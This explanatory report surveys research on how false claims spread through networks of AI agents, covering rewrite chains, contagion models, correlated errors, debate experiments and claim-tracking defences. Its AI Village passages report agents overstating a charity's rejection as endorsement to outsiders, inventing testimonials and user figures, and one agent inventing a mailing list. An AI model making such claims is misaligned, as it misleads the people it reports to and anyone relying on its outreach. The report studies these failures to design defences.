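# How errors and misinformation spread through networks of AI agents

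## What the problem is, and the simplest case of a chain of rewrites

Companies and researchers increasingly run AI agents in groups, where one agent reads what another has written and acts on it. A mistake in one agent's message can then pass into the next agent's work, and from there to many more agents. Researchers study how far such errors spread, what stops them, and how much the spread depends on which agents can write to which.

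One example comes from the AI Village, a long-running project that gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a common group chat. For a time their task was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks who qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) recounts that only Heifer International replied, and that it turned the tool down twice, once in a message to Opus 4.1 and once in one to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". Other agents then exaggerated the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to outsiders that Heifer had fully adopted the screener. Opus 4.1 had a correct note of its own rejection in its memory file, but still wrote that Heifer was deploying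 the tool globally. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, adds that the supposed endorsement was saved to memory as something to include in all future outreach.

In this report, an *agent* is a language model that acts on a task, using tools, memory and messages from others. A *multi-agent system* is a group of agents that exchange messages or pass work to one another. Its *topology* is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others, such as a chain, a ring, a star or a complete network, where every agent can message every other. A *hub* is an agent connected to many others, like the coordinator at the centre of a star.

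The *seed error* is the first false claim to enter the network, whether by accident or by design. In the Village it was the claim that Heifer had validated the tool. *Exposure* occurs when an agent receives a message containing the claim, and *adoption* occurs when the agent asserts the claim or relies on it. An agent that quotes a falsehood in order to reject it has been exposed to it but has not adopted it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a paper on error cascades, makes a similar distinction. It requires the falsehood to become a commitment or a working premise in what the agent writes, and does not count surface repetition.

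*Correction* occurs when an agent rejects the claim before adopting it or drops it afterward. It can be slow. In an earlier episode described in AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents then in the Village spent four days looking for it while humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. In a *cascade*, one seed error spreads to many agents through successive adoptions. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes cascades to agents treating each other's output as premises, to repetition acting as social reinforcement, and to the storage and reuse of unverified claims.

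Agents can also make the same mistake independently. When the Claude agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, Tekofsky found that they invented testimonials and user numbers, even though nobody had misreported a rejection to them. Some of the inflation in the Heifer emails may therefore have had nothing to do with Sonnet 4.5's message. Researchers can separate the two causes with an *exposure-matched baseline*, a comparison group in which the same number of agents saw the false claim but none could communicate. Errors beyond that baseline can be attributed to the network.

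### The problem statement

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts error propagation under "network effects", one of its seven risk factors. It defines a network as nodes, such as people, organisations or AI systems, and the connections between them. Its central concern is that a system that works as intended when tested alone can still contribute to harm once it is connected to others. The report uses the example of power grids, where the line most likely to bring down the network need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded.

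They describe three routes by which errors spread. Information can become corrupted as it passes along, as in the game of telephone, and then pollute what other agents and people read. Goals can become corrupted too, because agents that delegate work pass on instructions as well as facts, and the last agent may competently carry out a task that nobody intended. Someone may also plant an error on purpose, and the structure of the network may help it spread. Gu et al., Ju et al., and Lee and Tiwari had all shown in 2024 that planted content can spread from agent to agent.

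These routes probably need different defences. Comparing the text with the source document will catch a corrupted fact, but a distorted goal may contain no false statement, and only the person who gave the original instruction can recognise the distortion. An attacker can adapt to whatever check is in place.

Human networks have always passed on errors, but Hammond and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI networks to behave differently. They may be much larger, because software is easy to copy. AI systems also transmit information and act on it faster than people do, and because they are general-purpose, each may be connected to many more others. Finally, few companies can afford to train leading models, so many agents will run on a small number of similar models with the same weaknesses and biases.

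This is an argument rather than a measured result, and size, speed and density would help corrections spread as well as errors. It is harder to see a benefit in relying on a few models. An agent that checks the work of another agent built on the same model may well miss errors it would have made itself. Shared models also make the evidence harder to interpret, because copies of one model that fail in the same way can look like a cascade even when no message has passed between them.

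They therefore call for monitoring whole networks, including the share of exchanges that take place between AIs and how central AI nodes have become, because a bias too slight to matter in one output can build up with every pass. They also want simulations that are accurate enough to predict real behaviour but simple enough to analyse, and suggest that smaller models fine-tuned for a narrow domain might replace expensive ones. To make networks more robust, they propose using a wider variety of underlying models, releasing updates gradually, and adding security to the nodes on which most others depend.

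### A hundred articles, rewritten eight times

Hammond and colleagues illustrated corruption in transmission with a small experiment, Case Study 7 in the report. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions, with answers, for each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly, working each time from the previous version and under varying style prompts, such as "strictly factual", "for teenagers" or a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a new instance of GPT-3.5 answered the ten questions and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to below 60% by the eighth rewrite.

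Those models are now outdated, but newer ones have the same weakness. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that three frontier models of early 2026 lost an average of a quarter of a document's content over 20 successive edits.

The endpoints of Case Study 7 can be used to estimate the loss per rewrite. Suppose the score is 96% before any rewriting, and every rewrite preserves the same fraction *r* of the answers that its input still supported. After *n* rewrites the score is 0.96 × *r*ⁿ. Setting this to 0.60 at *n* = 8 gives *r* = (0.60/0.96)^(1/8), or about 0.94. At that rate, about half of the original score is lost after twelve rewrites, and the score is about 30% after twenty and well below 1% after a hundred, even though a 6% loss might seem tolerable to any one editor in the chain.

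That extrapolation is almost certainly wrong, because rewrites need not all lose the same share. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word synthetic news story through a much longer chain of 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated this 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average 8.8 details (34%) survived, but most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the count levelled off at around nine. The loss over those 20 steps implies a retention of about 95% per step, very close to the figure from Case Study 7. If that rate had continued, about a tenth of one detail would have been left at step 100.

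Eight rewrites are too few to distinguish steady decay from a rapid loss that later stops. The plateau also won't necessarily appear in other chains. The instruction encouraged summarizing, and the text shrank to about 50 words, so the nine surviving details may be what fits in a short summary of that story. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that with plain rephrasing, some chains fall into short cycles while others continue to drift.

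An average rate also doesn't show which facts are lost, or whether they are deleted or replaced with false ones. In the runs by Ghafouri and Ferrara, the name of the city always survived, while hedged phrases had a half-life of one step. A wrong answer in Case Study 7 could mean either that a detail had dropped out of the article or that a false one had replaced it. The difference matters because the next agent can look up a missing number but has no obvious reason to check a wrong one. Most of the loss in the 100-step chains was deletion.

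Rewriting can distort how certain a statement sounds, which a count of facts can miss. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured whether models preserve a statement's certainty when they paraphrase it. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one of several possible explanations for a finding, but the paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. With radiology sentences, the effect accumulated over repeated paraphrases, and one Claude 4.5 model had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five.

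Ghafouri and Ferrara, by contrast, found that confidence moved in both directions. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. Over 100 steps, the tentative texts became firmer and the confident ones milder, until nearly all scored around 4.4 on a ten-point scale. The two findings may be compatible, since Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences because they contained hedges, and a hedged sentence has more room to become more confident than less. For the spread of errors, the increase in confidence is the worrying change, because it turns one agent's guess into a plain statement, which the next agent can more easily adopt as a premise.

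Case Study 7 has two further limits. First, Hammond and colleagues did not report a test of each style prompt applied once to the original article, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from accumulation and how much from a few destructive prompts. Second, *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) points out that later agents may preserve, soften, correct or amplify an early false claim, but GPT-3.5 had almost no chance to correct errors because it had no access to the original article and nothing else to check its text against.

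### Rewriting in character

*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended the chain to 30 rewrites and gave the rewriters personas. It used GPT-4o throughout, with ten news articles and 21 personas ranging from investigative journalist to lifestyle influencer. At each step, an auditor model counted how many of ten factual questions the current text no longer answered correctly. The average count along a chain is its "misinformation propagation rate". The researchers called a rate of up to 1 a factual error, a rate between 1 and 3 a lie, and a rate above 3 propaganda.

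When all 30 rewriters in a chain had the same persona, 66 of 210 chains reached the top tier, propaganda. The young parent did worst, losing an average of 5.48 questions, while the politically neutral news agency, the medical and technology experts and the investigative journalist stayed below 2. Many of the worst chains began with small losses, got much worse between about the fifth and ninth rewrite, and then stayed bad, which is another departure from constant loss. In chains that mixed personas at random, 179 of 210 (85%) reached the propaganda tier.

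The labels "lie" and "propaganda" imply intent, which the score can't show because it counts missing answers. The persona prompts also encourage distortion, and some practically require it. Maurya and colleagues told the young parent to remove or downplay anything inappropriate or harmful for children, then supplied an article made up largely of statistics on murder, rape and assault. A model that follows those instructions will be scored as a propagandist. They told the sensationalist news agency to exaggerate the stakes, and the neutral one to prioritise factual accuracy. The ranking of personas therefore reflects, to a considerable extent, the instructions each was given.

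The more alarming result for mixed chains can be explained by the destructive personas in each chain, without assuming that diversity itself makes things worse. A detail reaches the end of a chain only if every rewriter keeps it. Each chain had 30 places and no persona could fill more than two, so each chain had to include at least 15 of the 21 personas. Eight personas had averaged above 3 on their own, so every mixed chain contained at least two of those eight, and usually more. One or two destructive rewrites early on are enough to lose details for the rest of the chain, because later rewriters can't see the original.

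Lost answers came back in a few mixed chains, where the number missing rose to five and then fell to one or zero. This happened with the articles on crime and cancer, which both report published national statistics, so GPT-4o may have restored figures it knew from training. Inconsistent marking by the auditor could also produce this pattern.

Prompts that push towards an outcome are common in this literature. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations with language-model agents, using six models as judges, and they flagged about half of the instructions as steering the result. That figure is uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human readers and tended to object to personality traits that the humans thought legitimate. A rerun of one telephone-game experiment provides stronger evidence. The original prompt told 15 agents to pass a message on "as accurately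 as possible". Without that phrase, the meaning drifted faster, and the decline was not significantly different from that of a group told to be as inaccurate as possible. A retention rate such as 94% therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

Each agent in a chain has exactly one reader, so a seed error can gain at most one new adopter per step. Better prompts would not remove this limit, because it comes from the shape of the chain. If every agent had two readers, and every reader adopted the claim and passed it on, the twentieth step alone would add about a million adopters. Real readers reject some of what they receive, so whether the error grows or dies out depends on how many new adopters each adopter produces.

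## What mathematical models say about when an error dies out or multiplies

In epidemiology, an outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average, and grows if the average is above one. Several research groups have applied the same reasoning to agents that read one another's messages. *From Spark to Fire* presents one of the simpler models, which follows a single false claim through a fixed network, round by round.

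### The contagion model

Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim in round *t*. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it in any given round with probability δ, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks alike. An agent that hasn't adopted it may do so after reading its neighbours' messages. Each message from an adopter has a probability β of persuading its reader. The model treats these messages as independent attempts, so the reader escapes only if all of them fail. Its chance of adopting the claim is therefore

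*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*)),

where the product runs over every agent *j* that can write to *i*. If β is 0.1 and three neighbours all hold the claim, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Putting the two changes together gives

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) *f*ᵢ(*t*).

The equation becomes simpler early on, when hardly any agents hold the claim, because almost every reader is still open to persuasion and two messages rarely persuade the same one. Each round then multiplies the level of adoption by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the *spectral radius* of the network. The error grows if βρ is greater than δ and dies out if it is smaller.

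The spectral radius is the rate at which messages would multiply each round if every agent forwarded every message to all its neighbours. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so the number of messages doubles every round and the radius is 2. In a complete network of six agents, the radius is 5. In a star of six, one message at the hub becomes five, and each of the five outer agents then sends one back, so the number of messages grows fivefold every two rounds and the radius is √5 (about 2.24).

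With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the three networks behave as follows:

| Six agents arranged as a | Spectral radius ρ | Growth per round, 1 − δ + βρ | New adopters per adopter, βρ/δ | Early outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 | dies out |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.75 | dies out |
| Complete network | 5 | 1.20 | 1.67 | grows |

An error can multiply without ever being held by all the agents at once. In the full equation, the complete network levels off with about 36% of agents, or roughly two of the six, holding the error at any time, because some drop it while others pick it up. An error that dies out can also spread briefly first. If it starts at the hub of the star, the expected number of adopters rises from 1 to 1.2 in the first round before falling, whereas if it starts at an outer agent, the number drops to 0.8 immediately. The spectral radius gives only the long-run rate,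 which is the same in both cases.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold from a separate model of unsupported claims, so the result doesn't depend on one set of equations. The growth condition can hold only if messages can circulate. In a strictly one-way pipeline, the last agent has no readers, so all forwarding stops after a few steps and the spectral radius is 0, however persuasive the messages are. But an error can still reach every agent in a single pass, and all the rewriting chains in the previous section have a radius of 0.

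*From Spark to Fire* describes tests in which researchers planted a random codeword in networks of five agents and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. In the one-way chain, coverage reached 92%.

Those tests also produced estimates of β and δ, which raise doubts about how informative the threshold is. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025, which is unsurprising because agents have no reason to reject a meaningless string. In logs of planted attacks, where the claims did have meaning, δ ranged from 0 to 0.10, and β was never below 0.2 unless a defence was in place. With values like these, the condition for growth holds in every network where messages can return to their sender, so it can't distinguish safer designs from more dangerous ones. With a message filter added, the false claim reached less than a fifth of the agents, but the condition for growth was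 still met because the fitted δ was 0.

β is supposed to describe the agents and ρ the network, but in the codeword tests the fitted β was 0.37 in the complete network and 0.92 in the chain. One explanation is that four copies of a message don't give a reader four independent chances to be persuaded. Each network's fit also estimates two parameters from only four points. *From Spark to Fire* describes the condition as a heuristic and warns against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

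### Accuracy needs links, and containment limits them

In the contagion model, a link between agents can only do harm. But developers connect agents because agents can also correct one another. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) weigh this benefit against the risk of contagion in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*.

Their version of the contagion model tracks exposure and adoption separately, and an agent that has rejected the claim remembers the correction for a while. When all agents are alike, the number of new adopters per adopter is *q* × τ × ρ. Here *q* is the share of exposures that lead to adoption, and τ is the average number of exposures that one link carries while the sender holds the claim. Checking claims in advance or rejecting them on arrival lowers *q*, and correcting an agent sooner after it adopts the claim lowers τ.

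One model of the benefit of links between agents assumes that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours, and that all the answers are independent and equally likely to be right. More neighbours then make the vote more accurate, so reaching a given accuracy requires a minimum number of links.

The worked example has 32 agents, each right 65% of the time on its own, and a target accuracy of 90%. Reaching that target takes 17 votes, so each agent needs 16 links. Each link carries 0.12 exposures. If a third of exposures lead to adoption, an agent with 16 links produces 16 × 0.12 × ⅓ = 0.64 new adopters. This number reaches 1 at 25 links, so networks in which every agent has between 16 and 24 links are both accurate and safe. If two thirds of exposures lead to adoption, 16 links already produce 1.28 new adopters, and no network meets both requirements. The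 two requirements become incompatible when more than about 52% of exposures lead to adoption.

If every agent has at least 16 links, the network's spectral radius is at least 16, however the links are arranged. The safest accurate network is one in which every agent has exactly 16 links, because hubs with extra links raise the radius.

The change at the threshold is less abrupt than the algebra implies. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 runs and counted a cascade whenever at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the claim. When a third of exposures succeeded, cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links, which is below the threshold, and in 19.6% of runs with 30 links, which is above it. Chance matters a great deal in a small network, and an error often dies out even above the threshold.

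A harder problem is that the two halves of the theory make different assumptions about how agents respond to what they read. An agent that votes over 17 answers goes wrong only if at least nine are wrong, whereas an agent in the contagion half can adopt the claim after a single message. If agents decided by majority, one seed error could hardly spread, and the upper limit on links would be too strict. If they tend to believe whatever they read last, the limit may be right, but they would not get the accuracy gain. The simulations don't settle this because they left out voting.

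### What a link carries

The upper limit also assumes that each new link carries as much traffic as the existing ones. This assumption fits a group chat such as the AI Village's fairly well, because reaching one more reader takes no extra work from the sender, but it fits poorly when an agent writes separate messages with limited tokens or time.

If each sender can instead cause a fixed total of *b* exposures, divided among its recipients, then doubling the recipients halves the exposures per link. A share *q* of these exposures succeed, so each adopter produces *q* × *b* new adopters, however many links it has. Niu and colleagues prove this for any network in which every agent has at least one recipient and all agents are equally susceptible. The same calculation applies if readers divide a fixed amount of attention among their senders.

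With a fixed budget, density does not affect whether a new error starts to multiply, but it can still affect how far the error spreads. In the fixed-budget simulations where two thirds of exposures succeeded, the predicted number of new adopters was 1.2 at every density, but the frequency of cascades ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. A comparison of sparse and dense networks is therefore hard to interpret unless it also reports how many messages each agent sent and read.

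The same researchers ran a test with a real model, connecting six copies of grok-4.3 in a ring with two links per agent, a network with four, and a complete network with five. They wrote 36 fictional tasks with two possible answers and planted one false answer in each. On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted the false answer directly from the agent that started with it in the ring, 1.333 in the network with four links, and 1.667 in the complete network. In all three networks, one third of the exposed neighbours adopted it.

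The experiment's design fixed that share in advance, so it doesn't measure how gullible grok-4.3 is. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, and the false report from a neighbour always had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, or answered "unsure" if the two were equal. It therefore switched to the false answer when its private source was at 0.74 or 0.78, and kept the correct answer when it was above 0.80. Two of the six reliabilities are below 0.80, which gives the share of one third. The three averages are one third of two, four and five neighbours.

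The test therefore confirms that an agent with more neighbours exposes more of them when every link carries the message, and that the model can compare two numbers. In 12 tasks, the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser networks. It stopped there for the same reason, since only agents with one of the two weakest sources could ever switch.

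### Errors that build up along a route

Contagion models assume that a false claim is passed on unchanged. In the rewriting chains of the previous section, however, the content changed at each step. Extra links can reduce that kind of error by shortening the route, so the content is rewritten fewer times.

*A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks* (Sur, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) models how information becomes distorted as it passes between agents. Each agent has a true value, such as a sensor reading, which reaches the other agents along the shortest path through the network. Each link adds or subtracts a small fixed error. Some errors cancel, but more error can accumulate over a longer path. In a complete network, where every agent is linked to every other, each of these paths has only one link, and distortion tends to zero as the network grows.

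That last result depends largely on how the error is scaled. Sur and colleagues set the error per link at 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of agents, so that the total cannot exceed 1. In a network of 5,000 agents, each link adds an error of about 0.0002. There is no reason to expect an agent to summarise more faithfully in a larger network. With a constant error per link, the complete network would still produce less distortion than a long chain, but the distortion from the single link between any two agents would remain.

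Distortion also falls unevenly as links are added. In simulations of random networks with 5,000 agents, it fell as the network became connected, rose to a second, smaller peak when about 3% of possible links were present, and then declined towards zero. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which sorted perceived values into bins about two error units wide, so an error of one unit could count as no error. Errors net out to one unit three times in four over three links, but over two links they net out to zero half the time and to two units the other half. A two-link route can therefore score worse than a three-link route, and the second peak lies close to the density at which almost all pairs of agents are two links apart.

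*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that total distortion in a single chain of tool calls grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and presents this as an answer to fears that errors grow exponentially. This limit follows largely from the definitions, because the distortion at any one step can't exceed 1. The more useful result is that individual runs should stay fairly close to the average. Neither model covers a false claim that many agents copy, because each tracks what happens to information along a route, not how many agents pick it up.

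*Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) models human gossip, including both how messages get corrupted or lost as they are passed along and how hearing from several sources helps. A yes-or-no message passes along separate chains to one learner, and each relay may flip it or drop it. If each relay has a 6% chance of flipping the message and never drops it, the message is right 68% of the time after eight relays and 54% after twenty. A learner who takes a majority vote and wants to be right 90% of the time needs about a dozen independent chains of eight relays, or about 270 chains of twenty.

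The learner in that calculation knows how often messages flip. Jackson and colleagues show that even slight uncertainty about the flip rates makes long chains worthless, because the learner can't tell the faint trace of the original message from a bias in the errors. The remedy is to limit how many times a message can be passed on. If a platform can't track that, it can limit how many people each user may forward to, which raises the share of messages that come from nearby. WhatsApp adopted a limit of this kind to slow the spread of false information. For this sort of error, a direct link to the source helps, but links that bring in more distant hearsay can make it harder to learn the truth.

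### Models that make the same mistakes

The figures of 270 chains and 17 votes are both based on the assumption that the sources err independently. Researchers have tested this for language models and found that their errors are far from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the one third expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, which suggests that shared errors will persist as models improve.

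These figures describe which wrong answer models choose when both fail, but the result of a vote also depends on how often they fail together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score, part of which all the models share. The hidden scores had an average correlation of about 0.59 between open-weight models from different families, and a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated samples of the same model.

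Extra voters average out the private part of the score and leave the shared part untouched. In their simplest model, where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*c*)

as the number of voters grows without limit. Here *p* is the accuracy of one voter, *c* is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *p* = 0.65 and *c* = 0.59, the result is about 69%.

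The worked example by Niu and colleagues assumes that errors are independent, which they list as a limitation. In that example, it takes 16 links to raise accuracy from 65% to 90%, and a range of 16 to 24 links looks both safe and accurate. With the correlation that Li and Hai measured, no number of links reaches 90%, so that range no longer exists. The correlation would have to be below about 0.09 to make 90% reachable. Better agents would help far more than extra links, because agents that are each right a little over 84% of the time could reach 90% even at a correlation of 0.59.

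The formula may still be too optimistic, because it uses only correlations between pairs of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. That is about 2.5 times the rate the pairwise correlations predict, although the result rests on only 17 problems. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a problem that every model fails.

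*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the vote also gave weaker models equal weight.

Hammond and colleagues recommended a wider variety of underlying models, but choosing models from different providers isn't enough to make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers when they judged other models' answers, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. These are correlations between the errors themselves, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.59 above. Mixing frontier and open-weight models gave more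 independent evidence, but didn't always produce the most accurate majority vote.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to look for useful differences between models without knowing how they work inside. They used a compression program to compare how 38 models organise their text, then checked which pairs made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. After correction for chance, shared errors were about half as common among the most differently organised pairs as among the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a network of agents more reliable.

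Shared errors could affect containment as well as voting. The contagion half of the trade-off uses one adoption rate for every claim. Suppose that agents built on similar models fall for the same falsehoods, so that a third of false claims persuade every reader and the rest persuade nobody. The average adoption rate is still one third, and a network with 16 links per agent still appears safe, at 0.64 new adopters per adopter. But for the persuasive third of claims, the figure is 1.92. Containing those claims would mean limiting the network to eight links per agent, half the number needed for the vote even with independent errors.

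## What controlled experiments found

The mathematical models do not show whether agents weigh a false claim against everything else they have read or simply adopt it. Researchers can test this by planting a false claim in a group of agents and counting how many adopt it.

### One misinformed agent in a debate of three

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied honest agents, some of which had read a false passage. They had a model write passages that were relevant to commonsense, moral and factual questions but pointed to wrong answers, and tested three open-weight models, Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Reading such a passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant or empty passages usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points, so the damage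 came from the false content, not the extra text.

In the debates, three copies of one model discussed a question for up to five turns. None, one, two or all three of them received the false passage. The group's answer came either from a vote after the discussion ("voting") or from the last speaker's final answer ("consensus").

Becker and colleagues compared these debates with a baseline in which three copies answered separately and the majority answer won. The same number of copies had read the passage as in the debates, so any difference in results comes from the discussion.

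With one misinformed agent, discussion never significantly improved on the silent vote. On the moral questions it lowered accuracy for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 under voting, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion usually raised accuracy, by up to 0.24 under voting and 0.29 under consensus, though Llama-3.3 did slightly worse with discussion on the commonsense questions.

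A debate with one misinformed agent can look robust even if the discussion corrects nothing, because the other agents can outvote the misinformed one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that agents err independently, and that each is right 80% of the time normally and 30% of the time after reading the false passage. If one of three agents has read the passage, a majority vote is right about 74% of the time without any discussion. Comparing this with the 30% for a misinformed agent on its own could wrongly suggest that the debate had changed that agent's mind.

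If all three agents have read the passage, the same vote is right only about 22% of the time, which is worse than a single misinformed agent. Discussion therefore has more room to help. The false passage also doesn't mislead every agent that reads it. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent gave the intended wrong answer on the first turn only 30% to 64% of the time, so even a fully misinformed group may include an agent that still has the right answer and can argue for it. But fully misinformed debates were still 0.16 to 0.45 less accurate than a single agent that had never seen the passage.

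When no agent was misinformed, the results of debate and silent voting were nearly always indistinguishable. This affects the trade-off described by Niu and colleagues, in which agents need links to become more accurate, because a program that collects and counts separate answers can provide the benefit of a vote without letting false claims pass between agents. Silent voting also used 900 to 4,800 tokens per question, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for debate.

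### How the false answer spread

A misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, while uninformed agents disagreed with each other in 7% to 39%, so peers had many more chances to switch to the false answer. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it switched to the peer's answer no more often if the peer was misinformed than if the peer was uninformed.

Speaking order also mattered. Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Some of that gap may come from the measure, which counts only agents that still disagreed at the end of a turn. When the misinformed agent spoke first, those agents had already had a chance to read its answer and had not adopted it. Under consensus, speaking last has a more direct advantage because the last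 speaker decides the group's answer.

Correct information could spread too. On the commonsense questions, giving one agent a true and relevant passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving one to all three. This difference was smaller on the factual questions, and absent for GLM-4.7.

These debates were a hard test because Becker and colleagues used only false passages that two other models had judged effective. On the moral questions, those passages cut a single agent's accuracy by 0.57 to 0.81, roughly twice the average for all passages. The researchers didn't test mixed groups of models or debates in which the speaking order changed.

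### A warning that helped and a verifier that did not

The simplest defence was one sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, this warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 under voting and 0.28 under consensus. It helped less often when only one agent was misinformed, because the other two usually outvoted that agent anyway. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting, so a developer could add it without knowing which sources are reliable.

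Becker and colleagues also added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never improved accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions for two of the three models. They attribute this to the list arriving after the agents had already stated their solutions.

### One seed error in six frameworks

Developers often use ready-made frameworks that give agents different jobs and pass work between them. *From Spark to Fire* followed a single seed error through six of these frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, AutoGen and CAMEL have agents broadcast to one another, and CrewAI and LangGraph use a central coordinator.

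The seeded error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. In the two broadcast frameworks, it had reached almost every agent by the third message step.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached 100% of agents. An error planted in a worker connected only to the coordinator reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The growth condition from the previous section cannot predict this gap, because it ignores where an error starts. Whether the coordinator accepted the claim and passed it on made the difference.

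To start each cascade reliably, the researchers wrote the seed into the first agent's system instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. The 100% figures therefore don't show that agents believe whatever a colleague tells them. In a separate test, the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Plainly stated claims reached the final product in under 12% of runs for every combination of framework and task except MetaGPT on rule-following tasks, where the rate was 46.7%. Deliberate attacks succeeded much more often.

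The two sets of figures also measure different things. The first gives the share of agents that adopted the claim, and the second gives the share of runs in which the claim remained in the finished work. Several agents could adopt a claim that doesn't appear in the final version. Even so, the contrast suggests that how an error enters the workflow matters a great deal, and that many ordinary false statements don't reach the finished work.

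*From Spark to Fire* also found that correcting the error at step 2 left one round of contaminated work, while correcting it at step 6 left 3.9 rounds. The increase follows almost by definition, since the measure counts the contaminated work that built up before the correction. It doesn't show that agents became more reluctant to accept the correction.

### Tracking claims between agents

The same researchers built a defence that sits between the agents, splits each message into separate claims, and compares each claim with a record of those already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree with the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. It either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be.

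Across plain insertions and deliberate attacks together, claim tracking kept the false claim out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when each agent reviewed its own output. The gap was much smaller for plain insertions alone. Depending on the framework, claim tracking succeeded in 92% to 100% of those runs and self-review in 73% to 100%. Most of the added protection was therefore against deliberate attacks rather than honest mistakes.

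It also used more tokens and time. Each usable, uncontaminated result took about 21,000 tokens in the fastest mode and 58,000 in the strictest, compared with 13,000 for self-review. The average time rose from 92 seconds to between 150 and 218. The checks relied partly on a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves, so a company without a trusted reference for its own work may not get the same results.

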